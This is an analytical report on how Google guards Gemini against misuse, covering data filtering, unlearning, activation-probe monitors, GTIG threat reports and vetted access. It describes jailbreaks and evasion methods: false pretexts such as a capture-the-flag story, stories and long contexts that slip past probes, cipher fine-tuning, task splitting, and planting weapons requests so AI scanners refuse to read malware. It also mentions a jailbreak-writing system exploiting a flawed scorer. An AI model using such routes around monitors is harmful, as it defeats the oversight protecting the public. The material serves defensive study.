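| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, filtering | About 21 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
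| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, filtering and later unlearning | About 21 billion | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, filtering and suppression | About 21 billion | 2.09 million | 0.01% |

The three teams removed different subjects and defined recovery differently, so only the last three rows, which come from the same experiment, are directly comparable. In that experiment, suppression during training clearly beat unlearning afterward, but even its result is tiny in absolute terms. Every model Glarou and Jaggi attacked recovered the removed knowledge within their testing budget.

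### Gradient routing

Filtering depends on finding nearly all the dangerous text, because the whole model can learn from whatever the filter misses. Gradient routing is a way to remove dangerous knowledge when some of the dangerous text is unlabeled. In ordinary training, each document produces a gradient, a signal that can adjust every weight in the model to improve its predictions of the text. With gradient routing, the developer blocks much of this signal for text labeled dangerous, so that mainly one designated part of the network learns from that text, and deletes that part after training.

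Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. In one test, they trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees. Filtering was the most robust method when they had labeled every such story, but gradient routing did better when some labels were missing.

The researchers attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the designated part has become good at predicting forest stories, it also helps predict the unlabeled ones. The rest of the network then has fewer errors to correct on those stories, so it learns less from them.

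The deletion can damage the rest of the model. Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, including "COVID" and "RNA". The table shows how much the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose above its original level.

| Stage | Virology text | Ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| After deletion | +1.69 | +1.94 |
| After repair on web text and retraining on two virology examples | +0.18 | +0.03 |

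At first, the deletion hurt the model's performance on ordinary text more than on virology. The repair restored most of the general ability but left a larger gap in virology. However, a relearning attack that uses only two examples is very weak.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Each layer of their network has a large core module and a small extra module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

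h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

- h_in is the layer's input and h_out its output.
- Eᵢ is module i.
- mᵢ is 1 if module i is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core module is always on.

The main test by Roland and colleagues covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. Virology text always trained the virology module but changed the shared core only about half the time. To remove virology, the developer turns off that module by setting its m to 0. The developer can also leave it on for approved users, so one training run yields several versions of the model. Filtering would have required a separate run for each of the five versions they compared.

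The researchers measured success with a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to become as good at the subject as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means that no knowledge was removed, and 0 would mean complete removal. When only half the training data had labels, gradient routing brought the ratio for the unwanted subjects down to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. A ratio of 0.60 is still far from complete removal, although some of the remaining ability is general language skill that also helps a model predict the text of a virology paper.

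With complete labels, the method closely matched filtering and resisted relearning about as well. The relearning test used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect a stronger attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They have not tested the method in a production system or at the scale of frontier models, and they don't know whether later training, such as refusal training, would weaken the separation between modules. The method would also complicate a developer's training system.

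### Unlearning after training

Filtering and gradient routing have to start before or during pretraining. Unlearning works on a finished model and needs only a small set of labeled examples, so it is much cheaper. One common version, gradient difference, minimizes

L = L_retain − L_forget

where L_retain is the model's loss on text it should still handle well and L_forget is its loss on the unwanted subject. A lower L therefore means better predictions on the text to keep, worse predictions on the unwanted subject, or both. Other versions push the model toward random guesses on the unwanted subject or disrupt its internal signals there.

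A few steps of fine-tuning can reverse all of these. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues ran an experiment that helps explain why. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs, including its poor predictions on Korean text, until the two behaved almost identically.

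The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster. Lee and colleagues also trained a new model from random weights to imitate the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Knowledge can therefore remain in a model's weights even when its outputs show almost no sign of it, and only a relearning test would reveal the difference.

This suggested a remedy based on distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one. Developers often use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models. If they first apply unlearning to the existing model, the new one learns its useful behavior without most of the hidden knowledge.

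Distilling into a completely new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They changed its weights according to

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_old + αβN

- θ_old is the set of weights after unlearning, and θ_new the set after the damage.
- N is random noise, and β sets its strength.
- α runs from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which replaces them entirely with noise.

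The damaged model then learned to imitate the undamaged one. A higher α made relearning harder, but the repair took more compute. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data. Even so, 60 percent of the cost of training a frontier model would still be a huge sum for one safeguard, though the extra cost is small if the developer was going to distill the model anyway.

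The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The method made knowledge of biological and cyber threats harder to relearn, but the model scored 4.88 percent lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Some other unlearning methods offered a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining.

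Shah and colleagues say researchers still dispute whether any unlearning method removes knowledge from the weights. They cite a finding that even quantization, which stores the weights with less numerical precision to save memory, can restore supposedly unlearned information.

### The cost to biologists and security researchers

A model can keep its general test scores and still lose knowledge that specialists need. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to check how much harmless biology their models had kept. They left out virology and medical genetics because those topics overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. They found no general loss of student-level biology, but they didn't test the knowledge a virologist would need.

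One sample question on biological threats asks which viral vector is good at delivering genes to both dividing and non-dividing cells. Researchers developing gene therapies need to know this, so a model that can't answer is clearly less useful to them, while it is slightly less useful to an attacker.

Glarou and Jaggi measured how much removing one subject from a model affects its performance on others. In their largest model, filtering out medicine raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and only 0.03 on general questions. Adding suppression brought these increases to 4.09, 0.59 and 0.16. Suppression was therefore fairly selective, but biology, the field closest to medicine, was still affected more than other non-medical fields.

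Cloud and colleagues doubt that filtering can avoid this problem, because much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. If the filter is narrow, a capable model may work out the missing part from what remains. A filter broad enough to prevent that may leave the model useless for biology. The experiments so far can't show how serious the risk of a model working out the missing knowledge is, because their models are too small to do much original reasoning.

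Cybersecurity knowledge is probably even harder to remove. Defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, and hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Details about a particular biological virus fit that description better than the ability to find a flaw in a program.

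Shah and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep a full version of the model for vetted users, so that legitimate researchers lose less, and give everyone else a version with the dangerous knowledge suppressed.

### What Google does in practice

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that completely removing capabilities from a model "has so far remained elusive technically" and might harm beneficial uses too much to be practical.

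Google appears to filter some training data. Rathi and Radford list it among the laboratories that use basic filtering for safety, and Maiwald and colleagues cite Gemma as a production model with filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues include the technical report on Gemma 3, a family of open models from 2025, among documents in which several developers mention filtering out harmful content. They found that none of these documents explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Harmful content can also mean abuse or toxic language, so a general statement about filtering doesn't establish that Google removes biology relevant to weapons.

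Developers of specialized biology models have been more specific about what they exclude from training data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

Any filtering Google did of Gemini 4 Argon's training data was not enough to rule out that the model had reached the CCL for CBRN weapons.

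## Activation probes: screening Gemini conversations for misuse

Refusal training sometimes fails, and Gemini 4 Argon may have dangerous abilities, so Google also screens conversations as they happen. An activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals, can do this with little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The company now uses such probes in public versions of Gemini.

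### Screening a conversation as it happens

When a user sends a message, the model splits it into tokens and passes them through many layers of calculation. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. The probe turns the activations from one layer into a score before the model writes its answer. If the score is low, the model answers as usual, and if it is high, the system intervenes. A score in between can trigger a slower and more careful check.

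Shah and colleagues write that the screening system can also use the earlier part of the conversation, the model's draft answer, the user's past conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the user. Each addition can make misuse easier to spot, but may require more computation or intrude further on privacy.

Shah and colleagues compare four kinds of detector:

| Detector | Cost | Delay | Accuracy |
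|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Very low | Very short | Competitive with costlier methods, and easy to retrain |
| Language model trained as a classifier | Somewhat higher than a probe | Somewhat longer than a probe | Can learn more complex patterns than a probe, but is slower to update |
| Language model with a prompt describing what to look for | Rises with the size of the model and the amount of text | Rises in the same way | Lower for small models that answer without reasoning first |
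| Human reviewer | High | Much longer than the others | May be harder to fool, since no known jailbreak works on everyone |

Checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of running Gemini. A probe is much cheaper because it reads activations that Gemini already computes to answer. Human reviewers are too slow to stop an answer in progress, so they are more useful for examining serious cases afterward.

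### How a linear probe works

The simplest version is a linear probe. It averages the activations over all the tokens in the conversation, which gives a single vector h, and then computes

score = w·h + b

- h is the average activation vector, which usually has thousands of entries.
- w is a vector of the same length, which gives each entry of h a weight.
- w·h is the sum of the entries of h, each multiplied by its weight.
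- b is a constant that moves every score up or down.

For example, suppose h has only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), w is (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b is −1. Then w·h is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and adding b gives a score of 0.5. The logistic function turns this into a probability of about 0.62. The system would flag the conversation at a probability threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

To train the probe, developers collect prompts and label each one as an attack (1) or harmless (0). They run the prompts through Gemini, save the activations, and adjust w and b to minimize the average of

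−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is the label and p is the probe's probability. For an attack with a probability of 0.62, this loss is about 0.47, and it falls to 0.01 if training raises the probability to 0.99. Gemini's own weights stay the same, so the developers can improve the probe without retraining the model.

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only 3,175 examples. Most of the probes were more complex than linear probes and first passed each token's activations through a small neural network.

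### Why long conversations are hard

Gemini can accept about a million tokens at once, enough for several large codebases. An attacker can hide a short harmful request in that much text, and averaging across all the tokens then dilutes the probe's signal.

Suppose that each harmless token scores −1 and that a harmful request consists of 20 tokens scoring 9 each. In a message of 100 tokens, the average score is 1, so a probe with a threshold of 0 flags it. If the same request is part of a 10,000-token conversation, the average is −0.98, so the probe misses it.

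The probe could use the highest token score instead of the average, but then every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, a harmless message of 100 tokens would set it off 0.01 percent of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would do so 59 percent of the time. One design that Kramár and colleagues tested had this problem. It caught every long attack but also flagged 44 percent of ordinary long prompts.

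The design they selected for further experiments is a compromise. It looks at every run of ten consecutive tokens and computes a weighted average for each:

v̄ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a learned weight that is larger for tokens that matter more. The conversation's score is the highest of these averages. A harmful passage therefore counts as much in a long text as in a short one, and a single odd token has less influence.

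Developers can also train a probe directly on long texts. That worked about as well in the team's tests, but the activations took up so much memory that training cost 22 times as much.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because attackers and defenders often make the same requests, which makes misuse hard to detect. Their tests therefore included harmless security questions, such as how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017.

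For the long attacks, the researchers placed harmful requests before, after or within large amounts of code. In other tests, a conversation began innocently and became malicious over several turns. The researchers also applied known jailbreaks to attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories. The table compares two probes with two Gemini models prompted to do the same job.

| Test | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
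|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Missed long attacks | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% | 13.42% |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
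| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% |
| Weighted overall error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

The selected probe performed nearly as well overall as the two language models and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. It also missed fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks than either model. But it did worse on conversations that became malicious gradually, perhaps because its training data included only 41 attacks of that kind.

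The most worrying result is that the selected probe missed 42 percent of the stories, even though the method was simple and needed only one attempt per attack. A more complicated method, which revised the prompt after each failure, was not significantly better at getting past the defenses. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense. Gemini may still refuse a prompt that the probe misses, so a missed prompt is not necessarily a successful attack.

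The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one about as good as the selected probe. When the team used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks, the scoring program at first counted a missing response as a success. As a result, AlphaEvolve sometimes wrote prompts so long that they crashed the servers, and the team had to correct the scoring.

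The study covers only what users send to Gemini, not what Gemini writes back. Its main tests are all about cyberattacks, so the error rates don't measure how well a probe would detect someone trying to make a biological weapon. The results are also too uncertain to show which of the top designs is best.

### Combining a probe with a language model

A classifier cascade handles easy cases with a detector that needs little compute and hard cases with one that needs more. Computer vision researchers used the same idea in 2001 to find objects in images quickly. In the Gemini version, the developer sets two thresholds for the first detector's score. The system lets a conversation through if it scores below the lower threshold and flags it if it scores above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between.

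The average cost per conversation is

C = c_probe + q × c_model

where q is the share of conversations that go to the language model. If the probe costs one ten-thousandth as much as the model and q is 8 percent, the cascade costs about 8 percent as much as using the model every time.

Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and sending Flash about 8 percent of prompts. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. A version that cost about one fiftieth as much as Flash alone also had a lower error rate. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results at every level of cost.

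### Finding 100 attackers in 10 million conversations

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are malicious, and a probe catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

The share of flagged conversations that are really malicious is

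P = rs / ( rs + (1 − r)f )

- r is the share of all conversations that are malicious, here 0.00001.
- s is the share of malicious conversations that the probe catches, here 0.95.
- f is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, here 0.001.

P is therefore about 0.9 percent, so if Google suspended everyone the probe flagged, more than 99 percent of them would be innocent. Suppose a second check keeps 90 percent of the true alarms and 1 percent of the false ones.

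| Stage | Malicious conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Probe and second check | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

Adding the second check means missing about nine more attackers, but it makes human review practical. A reviewer spending five minutes on each conversation would need about 840 hours to read everything the probe flagged, and less than 16 hours to read what remains after the second check.

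The 1 percent figure may be optimistic. The probe's false alarms are likely to be the harmless conversations that look most like attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14 percent of the harmless security questions in Google DeepMind's tests. At that rate, the second check would leave about 1,400 false alarms, and only about one flag in 17 would be correct. The 0.1 percent figure for the probe is optimistic too, since the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts. At that rate, it would raise 70,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations.

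### What to do with a flagged conversation

The simplest response is to end the conversation or replace the answer with a standard message. This reliably stops the answer, but someone with an innocent question gets no help. An attacker also learns that the request was flagged.

A gentler option is to have another language model rewrite the answer without the harmful parts. A user who asks about a computer virus might still get an explanation of how to remove it. But rewriting takes time, and the second model has to recognize what is dangerous.

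The system can also add text to the prompt that steers the model toward refusing. Shah and colleagues think this may bother innocent users less than ending the chat, presumably because the model can still answer if the request is harmless. But a jailbreak that has overcome the model's refusal training might overcome this instruction too.

Finally, the developer can switch the conversation to a weaker model. An innocent user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and the developer can learn how attackers operate. This is safe only if the weaker model can't help cause large-scale harm, and it works less well if attackers notice the switch and adapt.

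Some of these responses do more harm than others when the probe flags a harmless conversation, so a developer could choose among them based on the probe's score. The developer might steer the model at a moderate score and end the conversation only at a very high one.

### Live screening in Gemini 4

Google uses three layers of live protection against jailbreaks in Gemini 4 Argon, according to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site that summarized the post by Dragan and Popa. The first analyzes the request and the conversation's context. The second uses internal components to detect harmful inputs that look harmless. The third continuously monitors the model's reasoning and can interrupt a conversation that becomes harmful.

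The internal components may be activation probes, but the summary doesn't say so. Monitoring the reasoning goes further than the published work on probes, which covers only inputs. It could catch an attack that looks innocent until the model begins to work out what the user wants. But by then the model has already done part of the work, so the system has to act before the useful part of the answer reaches the user.

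Google also says that Argon blocks more CBRN prompts than its earlier models. That is encouraging only if Argon doesn't also block many more harmless questions about biology and chemistry.

### Fine-tuning services

Misuse is harder to spot when customers fine-tune a model on their own data, because an attacker can spread it over thousands of training examples, none of which has to contain a harmful request.

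In one kind of attack, a customer trains the model to read and write in a secret code and later uses the code to make harmful requests. Someone who checks the training data may see nothing obviously dangerous. Kramár and colleagues cite research that found that probes defend against cipher attacks better than language models do. One likely reason is that a model must work out what a coded request means to answer it, and its activations may reveal the meaning even when the text does not.

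Fine-tuning also requires different responses to misuse, because ending a chat does nothing about a model that a customer has already altered. Shah and colleagues suggest that a developer could require customers to submit their data to an internal team, which would fine-tune the model and test it before handing it over. This would be slow and expensive for a service with many customers, but the team could test how the altered model behaves instead of guessing from the data. Fine-tuning can also change a model's activations, so the developer would need to check that its probes still work.

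### Blocked users, privacy and missed attacks

Lowering a probe's threshold catches more attackers but also flags more innocent people, so the developer has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra attack it catches. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

If 100 of 10 million conversations are attacks, one percentage point of false alarms is about 100,000 conversations, and ten points of missed attacks is ten conversations. Under the weights, one missed attack would then count as much as about 10,000 false alarms. That may be sensible for an ordinary cyberattack if a false alarm only makes an answer more cautious. For an attack that could kill thousands of people, a developer should probably accept many more false alarms to avoid missing one.

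The selected probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary short prompts. If a security professional asked 20 such questions a day and the errors were independent, the probe would wrongly flag at least one on about three days out of four. Kramár and colleagues gave these false alarms the lowest weight because they consider occasional mistakes on such questions acceptable.

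Automated screening is better for privacy because employees need to read only the conversations that remain after several checks. The researchers also removed personal information from the user traffic they used to develop and test the probes. A probe that sees only the current conversation is unlikely to catch an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

For example, an attacker building ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, could ask for a program that encrypts a folder, then one that finds shared drives, then one that runs whenever a computer starts. Programmers write all of these for legitimate reasons, so a detector that flagged them would block a lot of normal work.

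Even when a user's requests are considered together, attackers can be hard to identify because they are rare. Suppose a user sends five requests, each of which an attacker is three times as likely to send as an innocent user. If the requests are independent evidence, an attacker is 3⁵, or 243, times as likely to send all five. But if one user in 100,000 is an attacker, the chance that this user is one is still only about one in 400.

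Banks have a similar problem. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split theirs across several days or banks. Lawmakers then made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the reports. An AI developer can ban users who try to evade its monitoring, but first it has to connect their separate requests, which may mean keeping records of past conversations and looking for patterns across accounts.

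## Google's threat reports: detecting misuse by account

Screening conversations one at a time can miss an attacker who spreads a task across many conversations, so Google also investigates attackers' accounts. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), a team that tracks hackers and propaganda campaigns, has published a series of reports on Gemini misuse since January 2025. These reports describe real attackers, whereas most other evidence about Gemini's safeguards comes from tests. Gemini refused some of the attackers' requests and helped with others, and Google usually disabled their accounts after identifying them.

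### What an account can reveal

An account's history shows what someone has been working on for weeks. The February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a group in China that used Gemini several days a week to fix code, do research and develop tools for breaking into computers. Many of those sessions could have passed for ordinary programming.

A high volume of prompts can also reveal an attacker. The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that a North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Few security engineers would write that many, though one might well write a single prompt of this kind.

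Accounts that share a phone number, payment card or device may belong to the same person, even if each looks harmless. An account's location can connect it to a network that hackers have used before. If an account's language, working hours and location all change in the same week, someone may have stolen or bought it.

GTIG can also compare activity in Gemini with activity elsewhere, partly through break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigates. One attacker used Gemini to look for email addresses and login details. Soon afterward, GTIG saw the same attacker target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defense sector. In another case, malware sent Gemini a fixed request for code. Google acknowledges that the request would probably not look malicious to anyone who didn't know that malware had sent it.

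Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says it looks for misuse of its consumer products with automated systems and human reviewers. They draw on usage logs, user feedback, social media and information from trusted partners.

### The comparison with banks

Shah and colleagues suggest that AI developers could learn from banks, which have monitored their customers for decades. American banks must form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity. They ask for documents such as a government ID and check customers' names against lists of known or suspected terrorists. If a customer seems risky, the bank may also find out who really owns the customer's company and search the news for signs of crime.

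Banks keep monitoring an account after they open it. Warning signs include connections from sanctioned countries, more activity than the bank expected from the customer, abrupt changes in behavior and a new owner.

The law against splitting transactions to avoid reports may be the most useful rule for AI developers to copy. It lets the authorities act against the evasion without proving what the money was for. A developer could likewise ban people for jailbreaking a model or sharing an account with unauthorized users, even if it can't tell what they were planning. Shah and colleagues propose such penalties.

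The comparison fails in several ways. First, opening an ordinary online account takes much less proof of identity than opening a bank account. Google reports that one China-linked group tried to use a program that automatically registers premium AI accounts, gets past the tests meant to stop bots, and cancels the subscriptions. A group with a steady supply of new accounts loses little when Google disables one. Stricter identity checks would help, but Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) notes that sellers on criminal forums already advertise deepfakes for defeating them.

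Prompt volume is a weaker sign of misuse when attackers pool their accounts. Another China-linked group used a relay service that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. If a group sends 10,000 prompts a day through 200 accounts, each account averages only 50, which is normal for a busy programmer, and each company sees only its own share of the traffic. Morris reports in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that attempts to copy Gemini's abilities have used thousands of stolen or fraudulent accounts. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends that AI companies look for relay services in network data, which could expose a whole pool of accounts at once.

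Users can easily disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Shah and colleagues note that a developer might have to prohibit VPNs before it could trust location as a signal. Many people use VPNs for work or privacy, so a ban would also shut out many harmless users.

Account theft is hard to detect when the thief and the real owner are both using the account. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that average prices for AI accounts on criminal marketplaces more than doubled in 2026. Thieves also look for API keys, the codes that programs use to connect to a model. A stolen account comes with its innocent owner's history, and disabling it cuts off the owner as well as the thief.

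A bank can add two deposits of $6,000 and see that the total is over the $10,000 reporting limit. A developer has no similar calculation to show that two harmless-looking requests make an attack, so someone has to judge what the requests could achieve together.

### What attackers asked Gemini for

In January 2025, Google found that attackers were using Gemini mostly to be more productive. Later reports describe a wider range of uses, including these:

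| Report | Attackers | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | China-linked group | Weaknesses in a system it had compromised | Gemini refused, then helped after the group gave a false reason |
| November 2025 | Iranian government group | Help developing its own malware | Gemini refused some requests, and the group tried several false reasons |
| February 2026 | Group based in China | Debugging, research and tools for break-ins | Gemini refused to create tools that would break Google's rules |
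| February 2026 | North Korean government group | Profiles of people to target and information on defense companies | The group used Gemini for the research |
| September 2026 | China-linked espionage group | A design for a system that automates early steps of a break-in | The group got no further than trying to build it |

Google disabled accounts or other assets in all five cases.

In the first case, the attackers got past a refusal simply by telling Gemini that they were taking part in a capture-the-flag contest. Gemini then gave them information they could use against the real system. The group apparently learned from this, because it began many later prompts with the same story. Google points out that the questions would have been harmless from a real contestant.

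The Iranian group posed as a student working on a final project or as someone writing an article on cybersecurity. It also gave Gemini a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which Google used to disrupt the group's wider campaign. This suggests that the reports may overrepresent careless attackers, since a careful group would have removed those details first.

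As of February 2026, GTIG had not seen government hackers or propagandists gain any breakthrough capability from AI. This fits Google's judgment that its models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro were below the CCL for cyberattacks. The support is only indirect, because the attackers GTIG observed may not have used the models as well as they could have.

### The September 2026 report

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers the second quarter of the year, according to Riley's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The report's main example is a criminal, probably after money, who broke into an organization's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. In less than six hours, the agents collected thousands of other people's login details. They searched for weak systems, fixed their own technical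 problems and changed network addresses without help.

Neither Riley nor Mitchell names the AI coding chatbot used in this attack, so the attack is not evidence that Gemini's safeguards failed. But it does show that a developer may have much less time to react, since an investigator who reviewed suspicious accounts the next morning would have been too late.

State-backed groups had more varied aims. A Russia-based group experimented with using AI models to search Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities. Iranian operators used AI to invent false identities and draft political messages. According to Mitchell, AI made influence campaigns more productive but had not greatly expanded what they could do.

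One criminal group put extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons into its malware, probably so that AI security scanners would refuse to read the file and miss the harmful code below. Developers who train models to refuse dangerous topics therefore need to make sure that security scanners can still examine files that mention those topics.

Riley reports that GTIG had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Two months later, Google announced its next report under the title *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Mancini (2026), in *Google*, quotes the company as saying that attackers now use AI to study software updates, identify the flaw each one fixed and build an attack on it, "all without human involvement". People who have not installed the update are vulnerable.

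The change is real but smaller than the title suggests. GTIG says the threat has reached "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several steps of an attack but at least one human operator is still involved. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, says the attacks exploit unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale, but don't use groundbreaking methods. Google also used the announcement to promote its security product, AI Threat Defense, so it had a commercial reason to emphasize the danger.

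### What happens after a ban

Disabling an account slows the attacker down and may interrupt an attack in progress. But people who can register accounts automatically can come back, and they learn from the ban that Google has noticed them. Google could instead watch an account for longer to learn about the attacker's plans, at the risk that the attacker uses Gemini for an attack in the meantime.

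Attackers can also switch to a model that Google does not control. In June 2025, GTIG found Russian government hackers using malware that sent requests to Qwen, an open Chinese model. GTIG later saw suspected activity by a China-linked group that ran open models inside hacked cloud systems. Riley notes that this kept the group's prompts away from commercial AI services, where a developer might have seen them. A ban is therefore most useful when Gemini can do something important that other models can't.

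Sharing information between companies can make it harder for people misusing one commercial model to switch to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a process similar to Google's. Anthropic disrupts misuse, uses what it learns to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, informs the authorities and other companies. Its report covers seven kinds of harm, including biological misuse. GTIG concentrates on hacking and influence campaigns, so its reports offer little evidence about how well Gemini's CBRN safeguards work in practice.

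### From investigations to better safeguards

Google says it passes GTIG's findings to Google DeepMind, which uses them to strengthen the classifiers and the model. Investigators can supply records of what real attackers ask and how they respond to a refusal, which testers find hard to invent. A developer can add these conversations to a classifier's training data as examples of misuse, and can write better responses to them for use in refusal training.

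The capture-the-flag case shows why this is difficult. If Google trained Gemini to refuse every question that mentioned a contest, it would turn away many students, and attackers would soon use a different cover story. A classifier that also uses the account's history could do better. A question about a contest is more suspicious if the same user asked the day before how to write phishing messages to a real company's staff.

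Findings from real attacks can also challenge a safety case. Suppose Google argues that Gemini 4 Argon is safe to release partly because its investigators will find a serious attacker within a week. A single group that used the model undetected for three months would disprove that claim. A year without finding such a group would support it only weakly, because Google might have missed one. The September report cannot help assess the claim, because the period it covers ended more than three months before Argon's release.

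### How much misuse goes unnoticed

The reports cover only misuse that Google caught and chose to publish, and they don't estimate what share it missed. Hultquist told ITPro (*We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*) that every attacker probably uses AI in some capacity by now. If so, the published cases are likely a small part of the total, though many of the others may involve Claude, ChatGPT or open models.

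Google could make a rough estimate with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. It needs two independent ways of finding malicious accounts, such as automated screening and Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. The estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

- n₁ is the number of malicious accounts that screening finds.
- n₂ is the number that the investigations find.
- m is the number that both find.

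For example, if screening finds 60 accounts, the investigations find 30, and 15 of the accounts are on both lists, the estimate is 120 malicious accounts. Google would have found 75 of them and missed 45.

The true number would probably be higher than the estimate. Careless attackers are easier to find by either method, so they tend to appear on both lists, which makes m larger and the estimate smaller. Attackers skilled enough to avoid both methods would hardly affect the figures, and they may be the ones most able to cause severe harm.

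## The Fairwind Program: access for vetted users

A developer can limit misuse by giving access only to users it has approved, instead of letting nearly everyone in and monitoring for attackers. Google does this for cybersecurity through the Fairwind Program, which it launched in September 2026. Members get Gemini models that Google has tuned to find software flaws, or models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

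Refusal training and filters are hard to apply to cybersecurity because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. A developer that knows who is asking can rely less on the wording of the request.

### Two ways to separate users

Shah and colleagues divide access control into two parts. The developer reviews the user and the intended use, and it uses technical measures to separate models that have the dangerous capability from those that don't.

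The review has to cover the use as well as the user, because a bank may pass every identity check and still have no reason to ask about virology. A student may have a good reason to study ransomware but be unable to prove it. The review also achieves little without the separation, because an attacker who can get the same help by jailbreaking the public model won't bother to apply.

Shah and colleagues describe two designs for the separation. In one, everyone uses the same model, and the system checks for permission when someone requests a dangerous capability. In the other, approved users' programs send requests to a separate online address, called an endpoint, that gives access to the more dangerous model.

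The shared model needs a detector, such as an activation probe, to recognize dangerous requests, and detectors make mistakes. A false alarm doesn't affect an approved user, because the system finds the permission and answers. The design doesn't reduce the harm from a missed attack, because the system never checks whether the attacker has permission. The design also allows narrow permissions, such as letting a hospital's security team analyze malware but not write it.

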